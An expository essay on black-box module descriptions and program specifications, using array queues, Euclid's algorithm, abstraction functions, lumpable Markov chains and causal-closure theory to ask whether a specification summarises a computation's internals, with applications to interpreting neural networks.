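# Black-box modules and program specifications as summaries of what happens inside a computation

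## What is a black-box description of a module?

A black-box description of part of a computation covers only its inputs and outputs, not how it turns one into the other. Programmers constantly depend on such descriptions because a large program has far more internal variables than anyone can follow. For example, a programmer who wants to alphabetize a list of names calls a sorting function, perhaps after reading a line of documentation, without thinking about the comparisons and swaps inside it. Researchers who study trained neural networks would like to treat parts of those networks the same way. How far they can do so depends on what a person learns about a part from its black-box description. People in cybernetics and programming were working on that question decades before large neural networks existed.

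### The basic terms

A *module* is a part of a computation that the rest of the system should interact with only through a boundary. Any code or component that uses the module is a *client*. The *implementation* is the code, or in a neural network the weights, that produces the module's behaviour. The *interface* is what a client has to work with: the names of the operations, their inputs and their outputs. The software engineer David Parnas (2002), in *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, defined it more broadly as the set of assumptions that a user may make about the module. The broader definition matters because a programmer can easily come to rely on something that isn't in any list of operations.

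A module's *internal state* is the values of all its own variables at one moment, together with its position in the code. A *run* is the sequence of states from a call to its return. Sorting a thousand numbers takes thousands of states, but the client receives only the result from the last one.

A *specification* is a statement of what a module must do, given what it may assume about its clients. Bartussek and Parnas, in *Using Assertions About Traces to Write Abstract Specifications for Software Modules*, separated this engineering sense of the word from the looser dictionary sense, in which any added detail about a thing specifies it further. Their example is the number of ones in a program's binary code, a perfectly good fact about the program that hardly anybody would ever require of it. One common form of specification, which they trace to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, has two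 halves. The *precondition* describes the states in which a program may start, and the *postcondition* describes the states after it has finished. For a function that sorts an array of integers, they might read:

- Precondition: the array *a* holds *n* integers, for some finite *n*.
- Postcondition: *a*[0] ≤ *a*[1] ≤ … ≤ *a*[*n*−1], and the array holds the same integers as at the start, each the same number of times.

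The second clause of the postcondition is easy to forget. Without it, a function that overwrote the whole array with zeros would count as a correct sorting function.

Two correct implementations can go through different intermediate states. Suppose both start from the array 2, 3, 1. Insertion sort, which moves each number left past any larger ones, goes through 2, 1, 3 on its way to 1, 2, 3. Selection sort, which finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place, goes through 1, 3, 2. The precondition and postcondition constrain only the start and end of the run, so they allow either sequence.

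### A queue in an array

Sorting is a poor example for some purposes, because the function keeps nothing for the next call. A queue stores items between calls and releases them in the order they arrived. OpenDSA's *CS3 Data Structures & Algorithms* compares it to a line of people. The queue used as an example from here on has three operations: *add* puts an item at the back, *front* returns the item at the front, and *remove* discards that item.

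One way to build it, which Open Data Structures' *Array Based Queue* sets out, uses an array *a* and two whole numbers. The start position *j* marks the slot of the next item to leave, and the count *n* gives the number of items. The items then sit in *a*[*j*], *a*[*j*+1] and so on up to *a*[*j*+*n*−1]. As items come and go this block creeps along the array, and it would need an infinite array if the positions did not wrap round at the end. With *N* slots the rules are:

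- *add*(*x*): put *x* in slot (*j* + *n*) mod *N*, then raise *n* by one. Precondition: *n* < *N*.
- *front*: return *a*[*j*] and change nothing. Precondition: *n* > 0.
- *remove*: set *j* to (*j* + 1) mod *N* and lower *n* by one. Precondition: *n* > 0.

The table follows a queue with four slots through a few calls.

| Call | Slots 0 to 3 | *j* | *n* | Items, front to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
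| (new queue) | – – – – | 0 | 0 | none |
| add 7, add 5, add 9 | 7 5 9 – | 0 | 3 | 7, 5, 9 |
| remove | 7 5 9 – | 1 | 2 | 5, 9 |
| add 2 | 7 5 9 2 | 1 | 3 | 5, 9, 2 |
| add 8 | 8 5 9 2 | 1 | 4 | 5, 9, 2, 8 |

The programmer of a client can work entirely from the last column. The client cannot access *j* or the slots, including the old 7 that stays in slot 0 for two rows after it has left the queue. It cannot access *n* directly either, though it could keep a tally of its own calls. If a client adds 5, 9, 2 and 8 to a new queue, the slots hold 5, 9, 2, 8 and the start position is 0. Both differ from the bottom row of the table, but every later call gives the same result in both queues.

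Other implementers choose different hidden variables. The University of Miami's *ArrayQueue* notes give a version with no count, which stores the position *f* of the front item and the position *r* of the next free slot. The queue is empty when *f* = *r*. The two positions would also be equal if the array were completely full, so this version treats an array of *N* slots as full at *N* − 1 items, and four slots hold only three items. A client could notice this by filling the queue, so the specification has to state the capacity as a number of items, and an implementer who prefers this version allocates one extra slot.

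### Ashby's sealed box

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) developed the idea into a general theory in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a book on the study of control and communication in machines and living things. An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, and must work out what is inside by applying any voltage to the inputs and observing the outputs. Ashby mentions a literal case in which someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether it was worth sending back for repair. SEBoK's *Black-Box System (glossary)* (2025), part of a reference work for systems engineers, credits Ashby for its definition of a system viewed only through its input, output and transfer characteristics.

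Ashby's experimenter records the box's input and output states over time, and everything the experimenter can learn about the box is a re-coding of that record. Two different machines can therefore be impossible to tell apart by any number of tests when their inner parts are hidden. In one of Ashby's examples, a spring turns a heavy wheel that dips into a trough of liquid. The other machine is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If the electrical values match the stiffness, inertia and friction of the mechanical parts, and both machines start from rest, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs in both. The array queues above are also indistinguishable from the outside, as long as their capacities agree.

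A black box's output may also depend on earlier inputs. Ashby imagines a calculator that will produce a 1 or a 2 depending on how a spot on a magnetic tape is magnetised, which depends on whether an operator closed a switch ten minutes ago. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from the machine's present state. One who cannot see it can predict just as well, but only by referring back to the switch, and will insist that the machine has a memory. Ashby sees no conflict between the two observers. On this view, memory depends partly on what an observer can see, and a record of past inputs can replace a hidden variable.

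### Parnas and the napkin

Parnas came to the subject through a problem he saw at Philips in the Netherlands, where he went to work in 1969 on a year's leave from his university. Over lunch one day, a compiler writer asked what opening a file involved, and a database specialist drew the layout of a control block (the record that holds the details of the file) on a napkin. The compiler team put the napkin in a binder and made copies. Months later the layout changed, but nobody corrected the napkin. The two products failed to work together, and it took some time to find out why. Parnas had felt at the lunch that the drawing was a mistake, but he admits in the 2002 essay that he could not suggest a better way to give the compiler team what it needed.

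Parnas published his answer soon afterwards in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and lists the results alphabetically. The first design has a module for each step of the processing, as in a flowchart. The second starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the others, an approach called *information hiding*. If a programmer later decides to stop packing characters four to a machine word, every module in the first design has to change, but only the module that stores the lines has to change in the second. The reasons for information hiding were practical. Separate groups could work with little communication,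 someone could rewrite one module drastically without changing the rest, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. For the last of these, Parnas offered only his subjective judgement that the second design was easier to understand.

Parnas noted in the 1972 paper that the two designs might share all their algorithms and data layouts and be identical once assembled into runnable code. The boundaries between modules would then exist only in the versions of the program that people write, change and try to understand. Parnas also acknowledged a design error, which was to specify too much. Parnas had specified the order in which one module must list the rotated lines, although clients needed only that each rotation appear exactly once and that they could find the line it came from. The extra requirement ruled out some good implementations, such as one that produced the rotations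 in alphabetical order from the start.

Parnas also tested specifications in a class. He divided the students into five groups, one for each module of a project, and had the members of each group implement their module by different methods to a common specification. Each module had four versions, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The class tried 25 of these, chosen at random, and Parnas reports that they "eventually" ran. This was a small student project that Parnas was recalling thirty years later, and "eventually" presumably means that some programs needed repairs first. But each version would have appeared in about six of the 25 programs, combined with different versions of the other modules, so the result is reasonable evidence that the specifications contained most of what the groups needed to know about each other's work.

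### A specification without a state

A queue poses a problem for anyone who wants to write such a specification. Add 5 to a queue that already holds 7, and *front* still returns 7. The effect of the call shows only after a *remove*. Parnas and others had at first dealt with delayed effects by means of "hidden functions", which no client could call and no implementer had to write, and which served only to describe what the module retained. Bartussek and Parnas objected that these functions suggest a data structure to the reader, and so supply information that is not a requirement. Their alternative describes the module by its *traces*, the sequences of calls made since it was new. For the queue, the core of it comes to four rules:

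1. *add*(*a*) followed by *remove*, on a new queue, is equivalent to no calls at all.
2. If *remove* is allowed after a trace *T*, then *T*, *add*(*a*), *remove* is equivalent to *T*, *remove*, *add*(*a*).
3. After *add*(*a*) on a new queue, *front* returns *a*.
4. If *front* is allowed after *T*, then adding an item after *T* does not change what *front* returns.

Take the calls *add* 7, *add* 5, *remove*. By the second rule they are equivalent to *add* 7, *remove*, *add* 5. By the first rule the opening pair cancels, which leaves *add* 5, and by the third rule *front* returns 5. The derivation uses no array, start position or count. It is the method of Ashby's second observer, who could not see the tape and went by the history of the switch. (Their queue has no upper limit, so an array of fixed size needs a further rule about capacity before it can satisfy them.)

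### Networks, interventions and the question

A trained neural network is a computation too. Its *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it handles an input. Its *activations*, the numbers it calculates from that input on the way to an output, are the variables that change, and one run is the sequence of activations from input to output. The obvious candidates for modules are its layers, which work one after another, and in a language model the attention heads, small components within a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They remain only candidates, because nobody wrote down what a particular head must do or what the rest of the network may assume about it. Engineers chose the wiring and training set the weights, so in Parnas's terms the network exists only in its runnable version.

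Unlike the bomb-sight, it can be opened by anyone who has the weights, who can then read or change any activation. An *intervention* sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the computation continue. A programmer with a debugger can do the same to the queue. In the bottom row of the table, changing *j* from 1 to 2 makes *front* return 9 instead of 5. Two rows further up, just after the *remove*, changing the leftover 7 in slot 0 to 100 doesn't affect the result of any later call, because the queue always writes to a free slot before it reads from it. No client could carry out either experiment through the interface, and no record of inputs and outputs contains their results.

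A person can know a module by its internal activity or by its specification, and it is not obvious whether the specification summarises that activity or only limits its results. For sorting, it seems only to limit the results, since the postcondition is the same whichever route the numbers take. The queue is harder to classify. Anyone who can see the slots, *j* and *n* can read the list 5, 9, 2, 8 off them (a function that does this is an *abstraction map*), and the list is enough to work out every later answer, so it looks very much like a summary of what the module contains. Yet the trace rules determine the same answers without using a list. Even a *deep specification*, one so complete that no client can tell any two of its implementations apart, would let an implementer store only a log of all the calls ever made and work through it afresh whenever a client calls *front*. No variable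 in that module would hold the list, although anyone with the log could reconstruct it.

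## What does a specification summarise?

Whether a specification counts as a summary depends on what it is supposed to summarise. The word "specification" is little help here. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, catalogued its overlapping uses and found no generally agreed meaning that stood up to close scrutiny. A specification might condense the state of a module at one moment, a whole run from call to return, or the set of programs that an implementer is free to write. It helps to separate these three because an argument that works for the state can fail for the set of programs.

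### The state of a module

Tony Hoare's *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972) presents a method for simplifying correctness proofs of programs with modules that keep data between calls. Hoare described the paper as little more than a formalisation of other people's work. As University of Washington's *Correctness of ADTs [Hoare]* outlines the method, the programmer writes preconditions and postconditions for both the concrete state (the actual variables) and the abstract state. A many-to-one function maps concrete states to abstract ones. This function, usually called an *abstraction function*, is the abstraction map of a data type. For the array queue, it gives the list of items from front to back.

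A small queue shows how much this function discards. Suppose there are four slots and each holds a single bit. The slots can hold 2⁴ = 16 patterns, the start position *j* has 4 possible values and the count *n* has 5, from 0 to 4. That makes 16 × 4 × 5 = 320 concrete states. The possible lists number only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. Take the list 1, 0. It can start in any of the four slots, and the two slots outside it can hold any of 2² = 4 leftover patterns, so it stands for 4 × 4 = 16 concrete states. The same calculation works for every length:

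| Items in the list | Possible lists | Concrete states per list | Concrete states in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 × 2⁴ = 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 × 2³ = 32 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 2² = 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 × 2¹ = 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 × 2⁰ = 4 | 64 |
| Total | 31 | | 320 |

All 320 states can occur. A client can reach any of them by adding and removing a few items to move the start position to a suitable slot, filling the queue with the right bits, and then removing items until the count is right.

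The queue takes nine bits of memory: four for the slots, two for *j* and three for *n*. Nine bits have 512 patterns, and in 192 of them *n* is 5, 6 or 7, which matches no list. The abstraction function therefore applies only when *n* ≤ 4, a condition programmers call a *representation invariant*. Course notes from the University of Washington explain that the concrete variables often hold more information than the abstract value, so they often need invariants that have no counterpart at the abstract level.

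The abstraction function belongs to the implementation. The version of the queue that stores two positions and no count needs five slots to hold four items, so it has 2⁵ × 5 × 5 = 800 concrete states. Its abstraction function is different but produces the same 31 lists. The University of Washington notes therefore tell programmers to keep the abstraction function out of the specification and put it in comments inside the code. Someone who has only the specification can work out how each call changes each list, but can't tell which list nine bits of memory stand for.

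In *Computational Abstraction* (2021), the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner explains what it means to "hide" information in this way using an idea from the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege restated the judgment that two lines are parallel as an identity: the direction of one line is the same as the direction of the other. Treating parallel lines as the same in one respect gives a new object, a direction. Turner obtains finite sets from lists in this way, by ignoring order and repetition, so [5, 9] and [9, 5, 5] give the same set. For the queue, the starting judgment is that no sequence of calls can distinguish two concrete states, and the restated version is that they hold the same list.

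Such a function is usually available, but not always. Sitaraman, Weide and Ogden (1997), in *On the practical need for abstraction relations to verify abstract data type*, describe the typical case as many-to-one, since many arrangements of pointers (stored addresses that link pieces of data) can represent the same binary tree. They argue that practical proofs sometimes need a relation instead, which can pair one concrete state with several abstract ones. For example, a raffle module's specification might fix the winner when ticket sales close, while its implementation draws the winner only when a client requests it. In between, the memory holds only the tickets, so it matches as many abstract states as there are possible winners.

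### A run

A specification of a function that keeps nothing between calls most obviously summarises a run of that function. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) uses the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A number *z* is the greatest common divisor of *x* and *y* if *z* divides both and no larger number does. The program first sets *r* to the remainder when *x* is divided by *y*. As long as *r* is not zero, it copies *y* into *x*, copies *r* into *y*, and works out *r* again. When *r* reaches zero, it outputs *y*.

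Given 48 and 18, the program's variables *x*, *y* and *r* hold 48, 18, 12 at its first check of *r*, then 18, 12, 6, and then 12, 6, 0, and the program outputs 6. A slower program could try 18, 17, 16 and so on until it found a number that divided both, and would reach 6 on the thirteenth attempt. If we record only the inputs and the output, both runs produce the same entry, which is that 48 and 18 give 6. The collection of all such entries is the program's *input-output relation*, and Turner treats the program as this relation when he says what makes it correct.

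The input-output relation is a summary because each run determines one entry, and many different runs could share it. It leaves out the middle of a run. If someone stopped Euclid's program at 18, 12, 6, the relation would have no entry for that moment, whereas a queue has a list between any two calls.

### The permitted programs

Turner writes the correctness condition as *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) → Gcd(*x*, *y*, *z*), for all *x*, *y* and *z*. In words, if the program *P* can output *z* when given *x* and *y*, then *z* is their greatest common divisor. The arrow goes only one way, so a program that ran forever on every input would satisfy the condition, since it would never output a wrong number. Programmers who want an answer have to require separately that the program halts. The condition defines a set of acceptable programs, and Euclid's algorithm is only one of them.

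The set is easier to count for a looser contract. Suppose a storage manager has blocks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and must answer each request, independently of the others, with a block at least as large as the size requested. A request for 1 unit has four acceptable answers, a request for 2 has three, a request for 3 has two, and a request for 4 has one. So 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 functions meet the contract, out of 4⁴ = 256 that assign a block to each request. One of the 24 always picks the exact size, and another always picks the 4-unit block. Nobody could learn from the memory of that second program, at any moment of any run, that a 2-unit block would also have been acceptable for a request for 1 unit.

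An implementation *refines* its specification when it does nothing the specification rules out. In de Roever's *Data Refinement*, this means that using the concrete program must not lead to any observation that the abstract program could not have produced. Even the queue's specification leaves the implementer some freedom. Turner's axioms for queues, like the trace rules of Bartussek and Parnas, specify what *front* returns after something has gone in, but no axiom covers *front* on an empty queue. The array version would return whatever old bit was in slot *j*. An implementer could just as well return 0 or stop the program with an error message.

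### Aggregates that are not sums

Researchers often call the merging of states "state aggregation", and aggregation also occurs in physics. In a simple gas at rest, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the particles. The positions and velocities of all the particles (the *microstate*) therefore determine the temperature, and a vast number of microstates share each value. Temperature and the list in a queue are both many-to-one functions of a detailed state, but they differ in how the parts of that state contribute.

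The philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, analysed what it takes for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of a system is *aggregative* if it meets four conditions:

- It stays the same when parts trade places, or when similar parts replace them.
- It stays of the same kind when the system gains or loses parts, and changes only in amount.
- It survives taking the system apart and putting it together again in different groupings.
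- The parts' contributions simply add up, without helping or hindering one another.

Mass meets all four conditions, and so does the total kinetic energy of the gas. Temperature depends only on that total and the number of particles. A property that fails any of the conditions depends on how the parts are organised, and Wimsatt proposed that scientists usually mean this when they call a property emergent. On his account, the parts and their arrangement can still fully explain an emergent property.

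A small change can break Euclid's program. Suppose the two copying steps are swapped, so that *r* goes into *y* before *y* goes into *x*. On 48 and 18, both variables become 12, the next remainder is 0, and the program outputs 12, which does not divide 18. If the step that recalculates *r* inside the loop is deleted instead, *r* stays at 12 and the program never stops. A gas, by comparison, becomes only very slightly lighter when it loses one particle. The instructions also have no separate contributions that could be added together, because the effect of copying *r* into *y* depends on what earlier instructions put in *r*.

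The list in a queue also fails Wimsatt's conditions, though the number of items in it passes. If two items trade places, the list changes and *front* may return something different, but the number of items stays the same. If the list [5, 9, 2, 8] is split into [5, 9] and [2, 8], joining the pieces in order restores the original list. If it is split into [5, 2] and [9, 8], joining them gives [5, 2, 9, 8]. Wimsatt accepted that a system can meet the conditions under one way of dividing it and not under another, and warned in a later paper that people are easily fooled when they carry a result over from one division to others. So "aggregation" of a program's states means only that many detailed states map to one abstract state, which need not be a sum or an average.

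### What the rest of the system can detect

A many-to-one function is easy to come by, and most of them are useless. The parity of all nine bits in the queue's memory is a many-to-one function of its state, but a client could do nothing with it. What is missing is a criterion for which details may go. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, first considers keeping whatever information is needed to answer a chosen set of questions. He then points out that this is too permissive, because anything could count as a map of anything else if the questions were picked to suit it. His remedy is to keep what matters at a distance. Let *X* be the detailed variables of some part of a system, let *Z* be nearby variables that carry its influence outward, and let *Y* be any variables further away. A summary *f*(*X*) is good enough if

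P[*Y* | *X*] = P[*Y* | *f*(*X*)],

which means that someone who has the summary can predict *Y* just as well as someone who has every detail of *X*. Wentworth's example is typing 4+3 into a computer. The exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit make no difference to anything more than a few microns away, because noise in the chip wipes them out, and only the numbers that go in and out have any effect further off.

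Wentworth treats a function call as the exact case. The function has a hard boundary, with no noise and no nearby region, and everything outside it is independent of its internal variables once the inputs and outputs are known. If a client has called Euclid's program with 48 and 18 and received 6, learning that *r* was once 12 does not help to predict anything the client does next. This holds only if the list of outputs is complete. If a function also changes a variable that other code reads, which is called a *side effect*, that change has to count as an output.

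Wentworth also counts the private variables of a class (a module that can hold data) as part of the exact case. The inputs and outputs of the latest call are not enough for this summary, because knowing that a client has just added an 8 does not determine what *front* will return. The summary has to include either the whole history of calls or the current list. For the one-bit queue, it needs at least 31 states, one for each possible list. Any two lists that differ in an item will eventually give different answers, and if they differ only in length, the preconditions will allow different calls.

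In *Research agenda*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner (2023) divides the discarded information into details of a computation's behaviour and details of its mechanism. Keeping only the five most significant digits of an output discards details of behaviour. Pseudocode discards details of mechanism when a line reads "sort this list" without giving the method. Discarding information about behaviour always discards some about mechanism too, because anyone who has the full implementation can recover the behaviour by running it. But a

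 summary can discard mechanism and keep all of the behaviour, as an exact specification of the queue does when it gives every answer but omits the slots. A type signature, which might record only that a function takes a list of integers and returns another, discards nearly everything of both kinds. Jenner is mainly interested in neural networks, where a description of a small circuit usually omits what the rest of the network does, and therefore how the network behaves on most inputs.

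### The argument for specifications as summaries

With these definitions it is possible to set out the argument that a specification summarises what happens inside a module:

1. A module has many more internal states than its clients can tell apart.
2. Some function sends each internal state to an abstract state, and merges only states that no client can tell apart.
3. The specification refers to abstract states, inputs and outputs, and to nothing else inside the module.
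4. A many-to-one function that keeps everything relevant to the outside yields a summary.
5. So the specification is a summary of the module's internals.

The queue satisfies the premises, and the argument holds for a module's states if its conclusion is that the specification summarises the rules by which those states change. The list, say 1, 0, summarises the queue's memory at a given moment. The specification is a set of rules about every list, and it stays the same as items come and go, so it cannot be a summary of the current state. It condenses the table of what each call does in each state. In the one-bit array queue, adding a 0, adding a 1, *front* and *remove* are each allowed in 256 states, so the full table has 4 × 256 = 1,024 entries. The corresponding table for lists has 90 entries, 30 each for adding, *front* and *remove*. The small table can stand in for the large one provided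 that abstracting and then taking a step always gives the same list as taking the step and then abstracting.

For runs, the second premise must change so that the function sends each run to its inputs and output. It then follows that the input-output relation summarises the runs. Whether the specification also summarises them depends on how narrowly it restricts the output. The definition of the greatest common divisor allows exactly one answer for each pair of positive whole numbers, and Euclid's program gives that answer, so the specification and the relation coincide on those inputs. This summary keeps only the inputs and output of each run.

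The argument fails if a specification is a set of permitted programs. If specifications were functions of the machine, each machine would have just one. But the program that always returns the 4-unit block meets the contract "at least as large as requested", and also "always the largest block", and also "some block or other". Nothing in the machine determines which of these is *the* specification. The program does determine the tightest specification it meets, but that is just its own input-output relation. Choosing it would mean summarising runs again, and would leave out the slack in the contract, which is the part an implementer most wants to know about.

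Wentworth's essay uses a function call as an example of summarising a computation that already exists. A few paragraphs earlier, he also describes a constraint on programs nobody has written yet, in which a function to sort a list must have the required input-output behaviour but its steps can otherwise vary.

### Norms and theories

Turner's objection applies even when a specification is tight. A definition such as that of the greatest common divisor describes a relation between three numbers, and it becomes a specification only when somebody decides that it is to govern a program. Turner contrasts this with a person who finds Euclid's program on a scrap of paper, does not know the language, runs it on a series of inputs, and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. For this person, the definition is a theory of the program. The same logical condition connects the definition and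 the program in both cases, but the two people respond differently to a mismatch. If the program is the version with the exchanged steps, which outputs 12 for 48 and 18, the person with a specification repairs the program, while the person with a theory gives up the theory.

Only the theory is meant to describe the program; the specification sets a requirement for it. A faulty module's specification can therefore be a good specification and still be false as a description of what the module does. The objection limits the argument above to correct implementations, where the requirement is also a true description. I see no reason to think it limits the argument further.

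Correctness is hard to establish. Turner observes that programmers seldom prove their programs correct and mostly just run them, and a test run also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. So the belief that a module meets its specification is empirical, much like the belief of the person with the scrap of paper.

The same sentence can also change from a theory into a specification. When engineers interview customers about what a new system should do, their first account of the requirements is a theory, and they revise it whenever the customers disagree. Once it settles, they adopt it as the specification and judge the system by it. Turner describes this change in Ludwig Wittgenstein's words, as an empirical proposition being "hardened into a rule". A trained neural network has no specification to start from, so a statement of what an attention head does begins as a theory,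 and if the head behaves differently on some input, the statement has to change.

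## When does a summary predict its own future?

Someone who has only the list in a queue can do without the slots, *j* and *n* as long as the present list is enough to work out the next one. To state this exactly, let *m* be a detailed state, *f* one step of the full system and *A* the abstraction map. There must be a rule *g* for abstract states such that, for every *m*,

*A*(*f*(*m*)) = *g*(*A*(*m*)).

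On the left, the full system takes a step and is then summarized, while on the right, the summary comes first. The maps *commute* when both routes always give the same result. A summary that meets this condition has *closure*, since more internal detail would not improve a prediction of later summaries. Closure fails exactly when at least one pair of detailed states has the same summary but steps to states with different summaries. Jenner's *Research agenda* makes this condition the basic test of an abstraction and adds that *f* and *A* together allow only one *g*.

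If the queue's slots hold 7, 5, 9, 2, with *j* = 1 and *n* = 3, the array version of *add* puts a new item 8 in slot (1 + 3) mod 4 = 0 and raises *n* to 4. The abstraction map then gives the list 5, 9, 2, 8. Applying the map first gives 5, 9, 2, and appending 8 produces the same list. The results match from any state with a free slot, because (*j* + *n*) mod *N* is always the first slot after the block of items. If the queue were full, that slot would be *j* and the new item would overwrite the front one, which is why *add* needs its precondition.

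Other summaries of the same queue do worse. The front item alone lacks closure, because the lists [5, 9] and [5, 2] have the same front item, but after a *remove* the front item is 9 in the first and 2 in the second. The number of items has closure, since *add* raises it by one and *remove* lowers it by one, but it doesn't help predict what *front* returns.

### Closed but useless summaries

Two maps pass the test for any system. One sends every detailed state to the same abstract state, and *g* leaves that state unchanged. The other sends every state to itself, and *g* is the same as *f*. To exclude them, Jenner proposes that the abstraction should also be as small as possible by some measure and help predict particular aspects of the output. Jenner admits that these two aims are vague and that this hides much of the difficulty.

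Euclid's program shows that a third kind of map can meet the two requirements. This map sends each intermediate state to the greatest common divisor of its *x* and *y*. In the run on 48 and 18, that value is always 6, so the rule *g* leaves it unchanged. This summary has closure, is very small, and predicts the output perfectly, but it contains nothing about how the program computes that output. Jenner thought that abstractions might need extra criteria to reflect the structure of a computation, but hoped that a good formal version of the two requirements would ensure this without them. The example is a reason to doubt that it would.

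Closure also depends on which operations the system performs. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* asks why computers store a real number by its leading digits rather than, say, its 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point. If addition were the only operation, the second choice would be almost as reasonable, since adding two such windows of digits gives the window of the sum, apart from a possible carry from the digits below. But multiplying by ten moves every digit up one place, so the old 1,011th digit enters the window, and it can't be recovered from the digits that were stored. With leading digits and an exponent that counts powers of ten, multiplying by ten just raises the exponent by one.

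### Merging the states of a random process

Many systems change at random, so the condition has to apply to probabilities. In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the present state. A chain is *lumpable* under some grouping of its states if the sequence of groups is also a Markov chain. This holds for any starting point when all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to any given other group.

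Suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and 3, and someone wants to merge states 1 and 2. If each moves to state 3 with probability 0.3, the merger is sound, because the merged state also moves to 3 with probability 0.3, whichever of the two the chain is really in. Now suppose state 1 moves to 3 with probability 0.3 and state 2 with probability 0.5, each otherwise stays put, and state 3 always moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Just after a visit to 3, the chance of going straight back is 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5. If the chain stays in the merged state for one step, it is more likely to be in state 1, which is harder to leave, so the chance falls to 0.383. After another step it is 0.368, and it keeps falling towards 0.3. The merged process's next move therefore depends on its history as well as its current state, which was not true of the original chain.

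Exact lumping is often unavailable. *Minimization of Dynamical Systems over Monoids* (2022) took 72 weighted networks of at most 200 nodes from a public repository, turned them into dynamical systems, and found an exact reduction for 21 of them.

### Two machines for one summary

A summary's current value may not be enough to predict its next value, but its past values can supply what is missing. Suppose a process cycles through *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and back to *a*, and we write A for *a* or *b* and B for *c* or *d*. The letters run A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. Either letter can follow an A, so the chain is not lumpable under this grouping, but the last two letters together determine the next one.

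*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of closure that allows for such memory. It starts from the *causal state*, a group of all the possible pasts of a process that give the same probabilities for everything that may happen next. The causal states and their transition probabilities form the process's *ε-machine*, the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its whole past does. Automata theory has long used the same construction. For example, a machine needs two states to decide whether a string of bits has an even number of ones, and 0110 and 11 lead to the same state because adding the same bits to both gives the same answer. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) offers this as a precedent for how a language model might reuse one internal state for many different texts, though it does not claim that these models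 literally are such automata.

Now let *X* be the full process and *Z* a summary of it. Rosas and colleagues build two machines to predict *Z*:

- The ε-machine of *Z* groups the pasts of *Z* by what they imply for the future of *Z*.
- The υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying") groups the pasts of *X* by what they imply for the future of *Z*.

In the failed merger of states 1 and 2, the υ-machine separates the two states because they have different chances of moving to state 3. The ε-machine can only track how long the process has stayed in the merged state, so its best predictions are the probabilities 0.4, 0.383 and 0.368.

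These machines give rise to three kinds of closure. *Informational closure* means that the past of *X* gives no more information about the future of *Z* than the past of *Z* does, measured in bits of mutual information. *Causal closure* means that the two machines match, state for state. *Computational closure* means that merging states in the ε-machine of *X* yields the ε-machine of *Z*, so the theory of the summary is a simplified version of the theory of the whole.

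The first theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that informational closure and causal closure coincide, although causal closure sounds stronger because it compares the structure of two machines as well as how well they predict. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of full pasts that predicts *Z* as well as possible, so any model that predicts equally well must include all of its distinctions. If the ε-machine of *Z* predicts equally well, it includes them too, and it includes no others because it is the smallest such model at its own level.

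A second theorem states that either of these implies computational closure, provided that the summary depends only on the present state. The converse is false. The paper's counterexample is a chain of four states, in which states 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The summary records A for states 1 and 2 and B for states 3 and 4. If the chain is equally likely to start in any of the four states, the letters look like tosses of a fair coin, so their ε-machine has only one state. Merging all the states of any machine gives a machine with one state, so the summary has computational closure. Yet it misses everything that could have been predicted, since the state's number determines the next letter. The coin-like behaviour depends on the start, because a chain that starts in state 1 always produces an A next.

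Rosas and colleagues propose that a system runs software when some summary of it has causal closure. Setting such a summary would give as much control over the summary's future as setting every detail of the system.

But the guarantee about control holds only if *X* includes everything relevant. Suppose a laptop with a low battery turns a warning light red one step before it shuts down, and an observer records the light and the shutdowns but not the battery. The light predicts every shutdown, but turning it red by hand would not cause one. Rosas and colleagues accept that in such cases causal states are only a best guess about causes, in the sense used by the economist Clive Granger, who said that one series "causes" another if it improves the forecast. They also concede that the theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, where an ε-machine may be too big to estimate.

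### Letters in a Hopfield network

One case study is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory with *n* neurons that are each +1 or −1. The designer chooses some patterns to store, and sets the weight between two neurons by multiplying their values in each pattern, adding up the products and dividing by *n*. At every step, each neuron takes the weighted sum of all the neurons' values. The higher the sum, the more likely the neuron is to be +1 next. A network that starts near a stored pattern tends to settle into it.

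The summary is a list of overlaps, one for each pattern. An overlap is the average, across all neurons, of each neuron's value multiplied by its value in the pattern, so 1 means a perfect match and −1 the exact opposite. If the pattern is +1, +1, −1, −1, then the states +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, +1, −1, −1 both have an overlap of 0.5. Because of how the designer built the weights, the weighted sum that reaches any neuron depends on the present state only through the overlaps. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities of the next state, and so of the next overlaps. With five patterns, five numbers are enough to predict which memory the network will retrieve, however many neurons it has.

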